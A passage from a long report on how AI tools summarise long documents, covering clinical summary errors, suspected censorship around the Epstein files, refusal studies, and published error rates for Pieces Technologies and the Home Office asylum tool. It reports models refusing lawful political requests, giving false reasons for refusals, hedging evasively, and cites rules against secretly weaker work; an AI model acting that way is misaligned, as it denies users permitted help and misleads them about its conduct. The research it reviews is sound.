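| 20 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 60% |
| 100 | 97 | 27 | 22% |

When the same judge checks a more accurate system, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, so the Duke result is weak evidence that most of the IP Insights flags were wrong. It is more relevant to ChatEHR because both teams adapted the VeriFact checking method, though they used different judge models. Some of ChatEHR's 2.33 errors per summary may well be statements that the record supports. Physicians would need to check far more than five records at each hospital to settle either question.

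### How far clinicians trusted the summaries

In the IP Insights study, 97.8 percent of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, 46.1 percent said they used it frequently, and 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science reads these answers as deep scepticism. They could equally be a sign of too much trust, since nearly half the clinicians were comfortable with little verification even though the detector flagged about seven facts per summary. How serious this is depends on which facts were wrong, because a misstated time of admission matters less than a misstated drug dose.

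It also depends on what the clinicians knew about which notes the summaries used, and nothing published seems to show what the screen displayed about this. The UCSF notice warns that summaries may be inaccurate, and tells staff to check the record and not to paste summaries into notes. It also gives the period each summary covers, but not how many notes from that period the tool reads. A doctor who follows this advice would check the statements in the summary but might never open the notes it left out.

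Good drafts can also make people less careful. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied another Epic tool at NYU Langone Health, which drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the pilot covered 100 admissions. Junior doctors changed less of the AI drafts than of drafts written by physicians, but senior doctors later found more errors in the summaries that began as AI drafts. The lead researcher attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to accept polished machine output without checking it properly. The senior doctors also rated the AI versions as more complete, so doctors writing under time pressure evidently leave things out too. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in the drafts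 to its source note.

Errors in a draft summary do not always reach patients. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 hospital doctors received AI-written discharge summaries by email every morning and were free to ignore them. epocrates, a medical news and reference service, reports that the researchers saw minimal safety risk and a possible reduction in burnout. The doctors were already caring for these patients, so they were well placed to notice mistakes. A doctor who has just taken over a patient needs a summary more but is less able to judge it.

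Stanford requires training before staff can use ChatEHR. A video explains the main features, advises on writing questions and stresses the need to verify answers before making decisions. Of 114 people who gave feedback on it, 99 said it had prepared them to use the system, but this doesn't show whether they later checked the answers. Shah and colleagues expect checking to decline as people get used to the system, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

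## When users suspect censorship: the Epstein files and other cases

When a summary of a document about powerful people leaves out a fact, users may suspect that somebody hid it, and they are sometimes partly right. Clinicians who find a gap in a patient summary have little reason to suspect this.

### The Epstein files

In late 2025 the US Department of Justice began releasing its evidence on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. The release came to more than 3 million pages. According to Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information*, it concealed the names of some abusers but exposed the identities of several survivors.

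People who asked AI assistants to analyse the Epstein files in 2026 got two kinds of refusal. NotebookLM returned a standard message that it could not answer. ChatGPT began to answer, but a warning then replaced the text. OpenAI said it was fixing the problem. Neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have published a full explanation.

Capacity limits affect anyone who works with these files. At 1,500 pages per million tokens, the whole release would take about 2 billion tokens, enough to fill 2,000 of today's largest context windows. But these limits don't explain why an answer would appear and then vanish. A model given too little text would produce a poor answer that stayed on the screen.

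The vanishing text suggests that a separate moderation program checks the model's output. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one that apparently screens both users' requests and the model's replies on ChatGPT's website for categories such as violence and sexual content. Evidence about sexual abuse could easily trigger it.

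NotebookLM's message is harder to interpret, because the tool can also fail to answer when its search misses the right passage. The New School's *NotebookLM FAQs & Troubleshooting*, a university help page, lists violence, sexuality and obscenity as triggers for the tool's safety flags. Given the subject of the Epstein files, a safety filter is the more likely cause, but the message alone doesn't prove it.

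Users who thought the content was the reason were therefore probably right, at least about ChatGPT. A filter for sexual content would block the same passages if every name in them were invented, so the blocking is not evidence that anyone was protecting Epstein's associates. Companies also have reason to be careful with the names. One victim has filed a class action against Google, claiming that its AI Mode search feature published victims' personal information.

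Earlier incidents had given people reason to suspect censorship. In January 2024, OpenAI stopped the investor Patrick Blumenthal from sharing "EpsteinGPT", a customised version of ChatGPT. Daily Dot (2024) reported that OpenAI told him the chatbot violated usage policies, and that he publicly asked why. OpenAI had warned him a few days earlier, and one commenter quoted by the Daily Dot accused the company at the time of "censoring all the answers".

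Later that year, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI fixed this within days but didn't answer the newspaper's questions about the cause. Several other names, including Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, still produced an error. Length can't have been the problem, since a name is only a few tokens long.

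### Refusals that had another cause, or an unclear one

In January 2024 the developer Matt Mazur posted on X that ChatGPT seemed to be refusing to summarise academic papers. Many users already believed that its answers were getting worse, and the post strengthened that impression. Mazur then investigated, and published a more cautious account in *Is the ChatGPT API Refusing to Summarize Academic Papers?*

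Mazur, who runs a website that summarises new AI papers, sent the same paper and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo ten times. The model refused about half the time. Some refusals included no reason, and one began, "I legit can't write a blog post of this length". The instructions contained 13 rules on matters like tone, headings and leaving out the authors' names. When Mazur replaced them with a plain request to summarise the paper, the model complied every time.

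The model received the same paper both times, so neither the paper's length alone nor a filter that blocks the paper whatever the user asks can explain the refusal. But the paper did matter, because only two of about ten others that Mazur tried with the long instructions produced similar refusals. GPT-4 never refused.

One reader suggested three changes, and each one seemed to end the refusals:

- asking for a blog post from the start, instead of asking for a summary and later calling it a blog post;
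- removing the rule against naming the authors;
- moving the rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

Mazur tested the first change about 40 times without a refusal. If the model had still been refusing half the time, the chance of seeing no refusals would have been less than one in a trillion. But three different changes each stopped the refusals, so the cause remains unclear. The instructions may have conflicted, or the request to leave out the authors may have looked like plagiarism. Mazur never determined the cause, or why hundreds of summaries in the previous two months had gone through without trouble.

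A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt5 20b oss censorship and limits*, is even less clear. The user asked an open-weight OpenAI model for a concise summary of a research paper and got disconnected snippets. The user called this censorship in the post's title, and the model's reply gave copyright as the reason. If that was the real reason, a content rule did cause the poor summary, but the rule concerned ownership rather than the paper's argument. A small model might also produce fragments because it can't follow a long argument. The user reported no test with a shorter paper or one free of copyright, so either explanation is possible.

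When an AI tool fails to read a document properly, the document's subject may influence how people explain the failure. In *Critical Regression*, a post on a Google forum, a NotebookLM user complained of shallow answers and unread sources after an update in February 2026. The user blamed cost-cutting and a failure to index files longer than about 380,000 words, although the official limit is 500,000. If the user was right about the indexing, a 400,000-word batch of Epstein files could fail for the same reason, and its reader would have much more reason to suspect a cover-up.

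### Models give unreliable reasons for refusing

Users can seldom establish why an assistant refused by asking it. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, from gun policy to the death penalty. At first, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times and gave length as the reason in 103 of those cases. The researchers later shortened such texts to 19,000 characters, about the median for the collection, and tried again. Some requests then succeeded, so length had probably contributed to those refusals. Others failed again, and the model still cited length, although it had repeated many longer pages.

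GPT-4.1 also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying with attribution. Other refusals mentioned events after the model's training data ended, but the model repeated other recent material. A model can therefore give length as the reason when it is reacting to the content, and its explanation can also be wrong when it cites a content rule.

The same problem appears in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. When asked for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named world leaders. The same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III.

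The form of a refusal can be a better clue to its cause than the explanation it gives. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that replace the answer, canned refusals that repeat the same text for different questions, and generated refusals that vary in wording. They assume that errors and canned refusals come from rules outside the model, and generated refusals from its training. This fits the vanishing ChatGPT answers fairly well, but it doesn't show what caused NotebookLM's message.

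### Omission as "soft censorship"

Noels and colleagues call all these refusals "hard censorship". They use "soft censorship" for an answer that leaves out important elements. To measure soft censorship, they used descriptions of 2,371 political figures that 14 models had written in response to "Tell me about" and a name. Another model checked whether each description linked the person to crimes, human rights or the United Nations' development goals. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned a link, such as an accusation of genocide, the researchers counted any answer that omitted it as soft censorship.

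By this measure, GPT-4o left out a widely mentioned crime for 9 percent of 310 figures born in one group of developed countries. But the researchers did not control for answer length, and three of the models that omitted most (Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude) also wrote shorter answers on average. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they use "censorship" without implying intent, a qualification that a reader who sees only the term could easily miss.

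Length alone could produce the result. Suppose there are ten equally important facts about a politician, one of them an accusation of corruption, and two models choose which facts to include at random. A model with room for eight facts leaves out the accusation 20 percent of the time, and one with room for five leaves it out 50 percent of the time, though neither has any tendency to hide corruption. In the comparison of 150 novels by Hicke and colleagues, the model with the shortest summaries skipped 43 percent of chapters, and censorship is an unlikely explanation for those omissions.

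A better measure would compare sensitive facts with neutral ones that other models mention equally often:

excess omission = share of sensitive facts omitted − share of comparable neutral facts omitted

A model that omits half of the sensitive facts and half of the neutral ones has an excess omission rate of zero, however short its answers are. If it omits half of the sensitive facts but only a fifth of the neutral ones, the excess is 30 percentage points, which a lack of space alone can't explain. Testers would still need to check whether the neutral facts were easier to find or understand.

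### Evidence that models withhold political content

Controlled tests using short requests give much stronger evidence. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models with seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five, including Chile, Japan and the United States, do not. Each model received each request five times, and the full test included 14,000 attempts.

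When asked for a critical flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14 percent of the time for the permissive places and 34 percent of the time for the restrictive ones. The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so these refusals probably came from the models themselves. They also counted 476 technical failures separately, so that problems such as broken connections wouldn't be mistaken for refusals.

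The Board could not tell whether the cause was training data, safety training or a deliberate restriction. Another study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, supports the view that training data plays a role. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT told the researchers in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots.

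Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, went further in isolating the effect of content. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in three versions of about 55 words each, changing only the cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
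|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with petitions in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

Neither length nor a lack of understanding can explain such differences. The Chinese-developed models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet the three that agreed to classify such requests recognised 95 percent as mere criticism. The experiment doesn't show who decided on the restriction or whether Chinese law caused it. It also used short requests, so it provides no direct evidence about summaries of long political documents.

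A model can withhold information without openly refusing. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models avoided the request in 23 percent of their political answers by hedging or pointing to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. A user could mistake this evasion for a lack of ability.

Political censorship is also difficult to separate from ordinary safety rules. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by replacing politically charged requests with a bland question about whether the model could answer questions on the same topics. They counted refusals of the bland version as censorship and concluded that most of the seven models they tested showed some form of it. But the bland version changes the task and the wording as well as the political intent. The place-name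 experiment is more convincing because almost everything except the place name stayed the same.

### A test that separates a filter from a capacity limit

The same principle can be applied to a long document. Suppose the resident with the 900-page bridge report suspects that her assistant is protecting the official who withdrew the repair money. She could prepare four files of equal length:

1. The original report, with the decision and the official's name on page 500.
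2. A neutral copy with the same layout, in which the official approves routine repainting and nothing suggests wrongdoing.
3. The original report with the disputed passage moved to page 10.
4. The neutral copy with its matching passage moved to page 10.

She then asks which official made the September decision, using the same words every time. She should start a new conversation for each attempt so that earlier answers don't affect it. She should also alternate between the files on the same day, because companies change their systems without notice. For instance, Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related pages rise substantially in August 2025.

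The table gives invented results, as the number of correct answers in 20 attempts.

| Likely cause | Sensitive, page 500 | Neutral, page 500 | Sensitive, page 10 | Neutral, page 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| Truncation before page 500 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor use of a long text | 9 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Truncation and a content filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Failed upload, or a search that misses the passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
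| Unstable reaction to the instructions | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

If the sensitive and neutral files give different results with the passage on the same page, that suggests the content is the cause, while a result that changes with the page in the same version suggests a capacity limit. In the fourth row, both versions fail with the passage on page 500 because the text never reaches the model, so she can see the filter's effect only by moving the passage to page 10.

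Repetition matters because refusals can be partly random, as Mazur's were. If a model refuses half of all requests regardless of content, and each version is tried once, there is a 25 percent chance that it will refuse the sensitive file and answer the neutral one, which would look like censorship. If each version is tried five times, the chance that it will refuse the sensitive file every time and answer the neutral one every time is about one in a thousand.

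When all four files fail, the resident can paste page 500 alone into a new conversation. If the model answers correctly, the passage itself is acceptable and the problem lies in the upload, the search or something elsewhere in the report. If it refuses, length is not the reason. This takes a minute, so most users should probably try it first. If the results are as uneven as in the last row, she should simplify the instructions, as Mazur did.

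Testing a summary is harder. She would count how often it mentions the decision, but a good summary might include the withdrawn repair money and rightly leave out the repainting. A fairer test would keep the event the same and change only the people and places, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did.

None of these patterns reveals a motive. For the Epstein files, a tester could learn more by making two further versions, one that keeps the descriptions of abuse but uses invented names, and another that puts the real names in ordinary business records. If the system answers only when the abuse is removed, the likely cause is a general filter for sexual content. If it answers only when the real names are removed, it is reacting to the people. It could still be doing so to protect survivors whom the Justice Department failed to anonymise, so the tester would need to try different groups of names. Nobody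 appears to have published such a test on the Epstein files.

A deployer can usually skip these experiments and check its own records.

### How users explain failures

Many users complain of censorship. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. They sorted 170 written answers about the most frustrating limitation by theme. Fabrication was the most common, at 22.4 percent, followed by censorship at 15.3 percent. Loss of context, such as forgetting earlier instructions, made up 10.0 percent, and usage limits 8.8 percent.

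These figures show what users complained about, but the researchers didn't check whether users had identified the cause correctly. Capacity limits may have caused some of the problems users blamed on censorship, and filters may have caused some they blamed on forgetting. The survey also probably misses many silent omissions, because users don't report gaps they haven't noticed. Open refusals are more memorable, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that direct refusals draw the most negative reactions.

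In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the idea that companies do this speculative, and regards the refusals found by the Oversight Board as the real problem. An investigator who treated omissions as evidence of distortion would face the same difficulty as Noels and colleagues, because a model can also omit facts when its answer is short or when it has read only part of a document.

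No published study seems to measure how often capacity limits make users suspect censorship. An experiment could cut off two reports at the same page, one on a political scandal and one on road maintenance, and show people a model's incomplete answers about each. If people blamed censorship more often for the scandal report, the difference would show how much of their suspicion came from the subject alone.

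## Published error rates and the duty to state limits

The organisation behind a summarising tool can measure how often it makes errors, but users mostly can't, so a published error rate could be very useful to them. A Texas company advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000 and ended up in a dispute with the state's attorney general. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a much higher but more informative figure, reporting that 9 percent of its AI summaries of asylum interviews were inaccurate or incomplete.

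### The rate Pieces Technologies advertised

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. By September 2024 the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so they don't show how a critical error differs from a severe one.

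When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its first million summaries, it reported a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1 percent, a limit 100 times higher than the one it later advertised. The announcement's highlights gave the rate as "<.001", which is the same figure written as a proportion. Adding a percent sign to "<.001" turns it into the rate the company later advertised. The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. The company may also have changed its definition, or somebody may have added the percent sign by mistake. A hospital couldn't have told which of these had happened from the advertised figures.

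In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, alleging that the company's error-rate figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The allegation relied on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, which long predates generative AI. The announcement didn't include a different error rate or explain how investigators reached their conclusion, so the true rate remains unknown.

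Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said it had reported its rate accurately, using an independently developed system that classed errors by severity. It objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products, although the press release did. It also pointed out that the industry had no common way to classify such errors in hospital summaries. That is a fair point, and a good reason to publish the definition alongside the rate, because two companies that define "severe" differently could get very different rates from the same summaries.

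The settlement requires this. It imposed no fine, but McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* lists several duties that last five years, unless the parties agree to end them sooner:

- If Pieces cites a metric in its marketing, it must define the metric and explain how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings.
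- It must give customers documentation on the data or models used in training, the product's intended use, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and any misuse that makes errors more likely.
- The documentation must also contain what users need to understand the output and watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

Under the *Voluntary Compliance* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaching such an agreement is prima facie evidence that the company violated the law. This evidence is enough to establish a violation unless the company can rebut it.

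The settlement doesn't specify what the metric should measure. Pieces could define severe hallucinations narrowly, explain how it counts them, and publish no figure for omissions. The duty to disclose known limitations might cover omissions, but if Pieces only said that summaries can leave things out, a hospital would still know very little about how often that happens.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

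The UK Home Office has built a tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, that summarises the transcripts of applicants' interviews, which officials use when deciding asylum claims. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended.

The transcripts are much shorter than books. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives their length as 50 pages or more. At Google's ratio of 1,500 pages to a million tokens, 50 pages is about 33,000 tokens, a third of the length at which a document counts as very long. GPT-4o can take in 128,000 tokens, so the size of its context window probably didn't cause the errors.

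The department tested the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. Technical specialists checked every summary before any official used it, and withdrew the 9 percent they found inaccurate or incomplete. Officials saw only the summaries that passed, yet 23 percent of survey respondents were not fully confident in the information. Only 26 of the 60 officials in the first phase answered the survey, and the evaluation left out the six replies from the second, so the 23 percent is probably six people. Even if those 26 were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 42 percent. Of the respondents, 77 percent felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent felt it gave the right amount of information.

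Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials logged their own times. Some reported saving little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript, so officials had to search for the source of any sentence they doubted. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

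The tool went into general use in late April 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports figures the department has since disclosed in response to freedom of information requests. Its specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, or 22 percent. The other 19 are unexplained. If they never received a verdict, the failure rate among the rest is 24 percent. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed this way failed that review. If the second verdict is final, 15 percent of the 203 failed.

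The definition of failure matters more than these differences. The specialists score each summary on five criteria, but it fails only if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone can't fail it. Reviewers might fail a summary with huge gaps by judging it not useful. But if an applicant describes three arrests and the summary leaves out the one that led her to flee, it could still pass, because every sentence in it could be true and an official could still get a good general idea of the case from it.

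The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' view that the rates of 22 and 15 percent are significantly higher than the pilot's 9 percent. They are higher, but the criteria have changed. Missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary in the pilot. Now it is not enough on its own to fail one, but a summary can fail for not being useful. The tool may have got worse, or the department may be applying a different standard.

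The public knows about the later checks only because people asked for them. The Home Office also refused a request for more information about how it evaluated its pilots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's freedom of information law, upheld that refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

### Does it matter if officials read everything?

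The department defends the tools by saying that the summary never replaces the evidence. Norris (2026) says in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. A spokesperson repeated in October that staff can't use the tools in isolation and that the department will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If officials read the whole transcript carefully, they have a good chance of noticing errors or omissions in the summary.

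A summary can save time even for officials who read the whole transcript, because people read faster when they already know what a text is about. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Illingworth therefore goes too far in objecting that the 23 minutes of reading time are saved only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But 49 minutes at 250 words a minute is enough for only about 25 pages of 500 words, so an official with a 50-page transcript would have to skim or skip half of it. The evaluation doesn't give the average transcript length, so we can't tell from the figures whether officials had time to read everything.

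An official may also read both the summary and the interview transcript without comparing them. Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical policy briefing, that officials don't have to check the summary against the transcript. An official who reads the summary first may then read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind.

Applicants are best placed to notice an omission because they know what happened, just as the readers in the 2024 study knew their novels. But they can't check for omissions, because the Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses the tool in their case, and they can't see or correct the summary.

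### What a usable error rate has to state

To use an error rate, a reader needs to know what it counts, how long the documents were, how it treats omissions, who did the checking and how many cases they checked.

The unit can change the number enormously. If a share *p* of the facts in a summary are wrong, the summary contains *n* facts and errors fall at random, then:

share of summaries with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

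IP Insights, the hospital tool, had roughly one flagged fact in ten and about 60 facts per summary. If errors are independent, 99.8 percent of its summaries would contain at least one flagged fact. A supplier could describe the same performance as "90 percent of facts correct" or "nearly every summary contains an error". Pieces' chief executive spoke in 2023 of errors per million summaries, which suggests that the company counted summaries. If it counted facts instead, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about one bad summary in 1,700, at 60 facts per summary. A rate limited to severe errors also needs a definition of severity, preferably with examples.

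An average error rate can hide how badly a tool does on long documents. Suppose a tool fails on 2 percent of short records and 20 percent of very long ones, and nine records in ten are short. Its overall failure rate is 3.8 percent, which is accurate for the collection but badly misleading for a doctor with a very long record. Publishing separate rates for a few ranges of length would solve this.

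Omissions need their own error rate, because a rate based only on what a summary states will usually fall if the tool writes less. A summary of one true sentence would score perfectly. To measure omissions, someone who has read the source has to decide which facts a summary should include, ideally before seeing the summary.

Error rates depend heavily on who checks, as the Home Office's own records show. Officials can report a bad summary by email, and Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months. The department handled an estimated 70,000 cases in that period. If each case had a summary, officials reported about one summary in 10,000, yet 15 to 22 percent of the tool's summaries failed specialist checks. A company that counted only user complaints could therefore calculate a tiny error rate in good faith.

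Then there is sample size. If checkers examine *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p* only if:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, but people are unlikely to have compared that many with the patients' records. An automatic checker could do it, but its own mistakes would have to be rarer than the errors it was counting.

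A sample of 203 summaries is enough for a rough estimate. If the Home Office chose them at random, its 22 percent figure means a true rate between about 17 and 28 percent. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number checked, not the share. The Open Rights Group's complaint that the department checked only 0.3 percent of summaries is therefore weaker than the criticism that nobody outside the department knows how it chose the 203. The sample is also too small to show whether the tool does worse for particular nationalities or for the longest interviews.

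The table applies these requirements to the published figures.

| Information needed | Pieces' advertised rate | Home Office pilot, 2024 | Home Office checks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Hallucination rate", with no unit | Summaries withdrawn | Summaries failed |
| Document length | Not stated | Up to 50 pages or more, no average | Not stated |
| Omissions | Not stated | Counted together with inaccuracies | Scored, but can't fail a summary alone |
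| Who checked | Not stated | Technical specialists | The department's specialists |
| Sample size | Not stated | Every summary, total not stated | 203, method of selection not stated |

The pilot comes closest to providing a usable error rate. A reader can tell that specialists reviewed every summary and that missing information counted against it. The Home Office could have added the total number of summaries, the average transcript length, and separate figures for inaccuracies and omissions in only a few more lines.

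Publishing the 9 percent has also given the department's critics their best-known figure. Norris was still citing it one week before the rollout, in answer to a question about error rates, and the Open Rights Group cites it in arguing for the tool's suspension. A supplier that publishes no error rates avoids giving its critics such a figure, which is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory.

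### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A provider who knows a high-risk tool misses more in longer documents would have to disclose this.

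The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a metric, so a provider could choose one that ignores omissions. The instructions go to the deployer, which may not pass them on to its staff or to the people whose records the system summarises. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

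The listed uses include helping authorities examine asylum applications. The Act exempts systems that only carry out a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, and its introductory text gives file-handling software as an example. A provider could argue that a summary is only preparation. A critic could reply that a summary selects which facts an official sees first, so it can affect the decision in a way that an index can't. The Act doesn't normally apply to a British ministry deciding British cases, and an ordinary assistant that summarises a novel is not high-risk.

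The UK has a public register in which government departments describe the algorithms they use. Illingworth found that it included summarising tools from the courts, prosecutors and schools inspectorate, but neither of the Home Office's asylum tools. The Home Office says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

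OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says models should not deliberately mislead, whether through false statements or selective framing. It also says they should be open about how confident they are, what they can do and what they have done, especially where a user might not expect a mistake, and should not secretly put in less effort than a task calls for.

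Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more explicit about incomplete work. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, and it should not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. The constitution also lists honesty about what one did and didn't do among the standards of a good professional. A model that opened only ten sections of the bridge report but summarised the whole inquiry without saying so would fall short of that standard.

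Under the constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if the deployer would prefer otherwise, so they can look for help elsewhere. But it doesn't have to explain why. This is reasonable because an explanation can reveal how to get round a safeguard. However, a user may then learn that an answer is incomplete without learning whether the cause was the document's length or its content.

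Both documents govern the model's behaviour but not the software around it, which may cut off a file or remove an answer. Neither commits its company to publishing error rates by document length.

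## What to tell users, and what has been tested

A deployer that knows its system's error rates still has to explain the system's limits in a few words on a screen, beside an answer that sounds complete. Researchers have tested how people react to some of the wording it might use, including "I'm not sure", a label saying that AI wrote the text, and several kinds of refusal. But these tests used quiz questions, a short video, product reviews and harmful requests, so applying the results to very long documents is partly guesswork.

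### What "I'm not sure" does to trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its wording. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. They couldn't see the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which served as its own estimate.

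To compare confidence with results, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share correct|)

With all three models, people's ratings of how likely an answer was to be correct had a much larger error than the model's own estimates. For example, if people rated every answer 90 percent likely to be correct and only 55 percent were, the error would be 35 points. On multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from trusting the answers too much. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the models' estimates were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people's ratings. Guessing would give 50 percent.

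In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers of three lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them spot errors. A fluent, full-page summary that covers only a third of a report may have the same effect, though these participants read short explanations, not summaries.

The expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence as intended, and "I am not sure" lowered it considerably. The researchers then simulated a system that always matches its wording to its own confidence estimate, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. This brought people's confidence much closer to the models' actual accuracy. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also gave their own answers, they did not answer more questions correctly. Most lacked the knowledge to correct an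 answer they doubted. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

Doubting an answer is therefore of limited use to someone who has nothing to check it against. Someone who has just uploaded a report can check the answer against it, as long as the warning says where to look.

Expressions of doubt can also make people rely on an answer too little. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and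 "certain" is far too large to be.

"I'm not sure" is a poor way for an assistant to tell users that it read only part of a document. If it finds an official's name on page 12, the answer is correct no matter how many later pages it skipped, but most people would disregard the answer if the assistant said it wasn't sure.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

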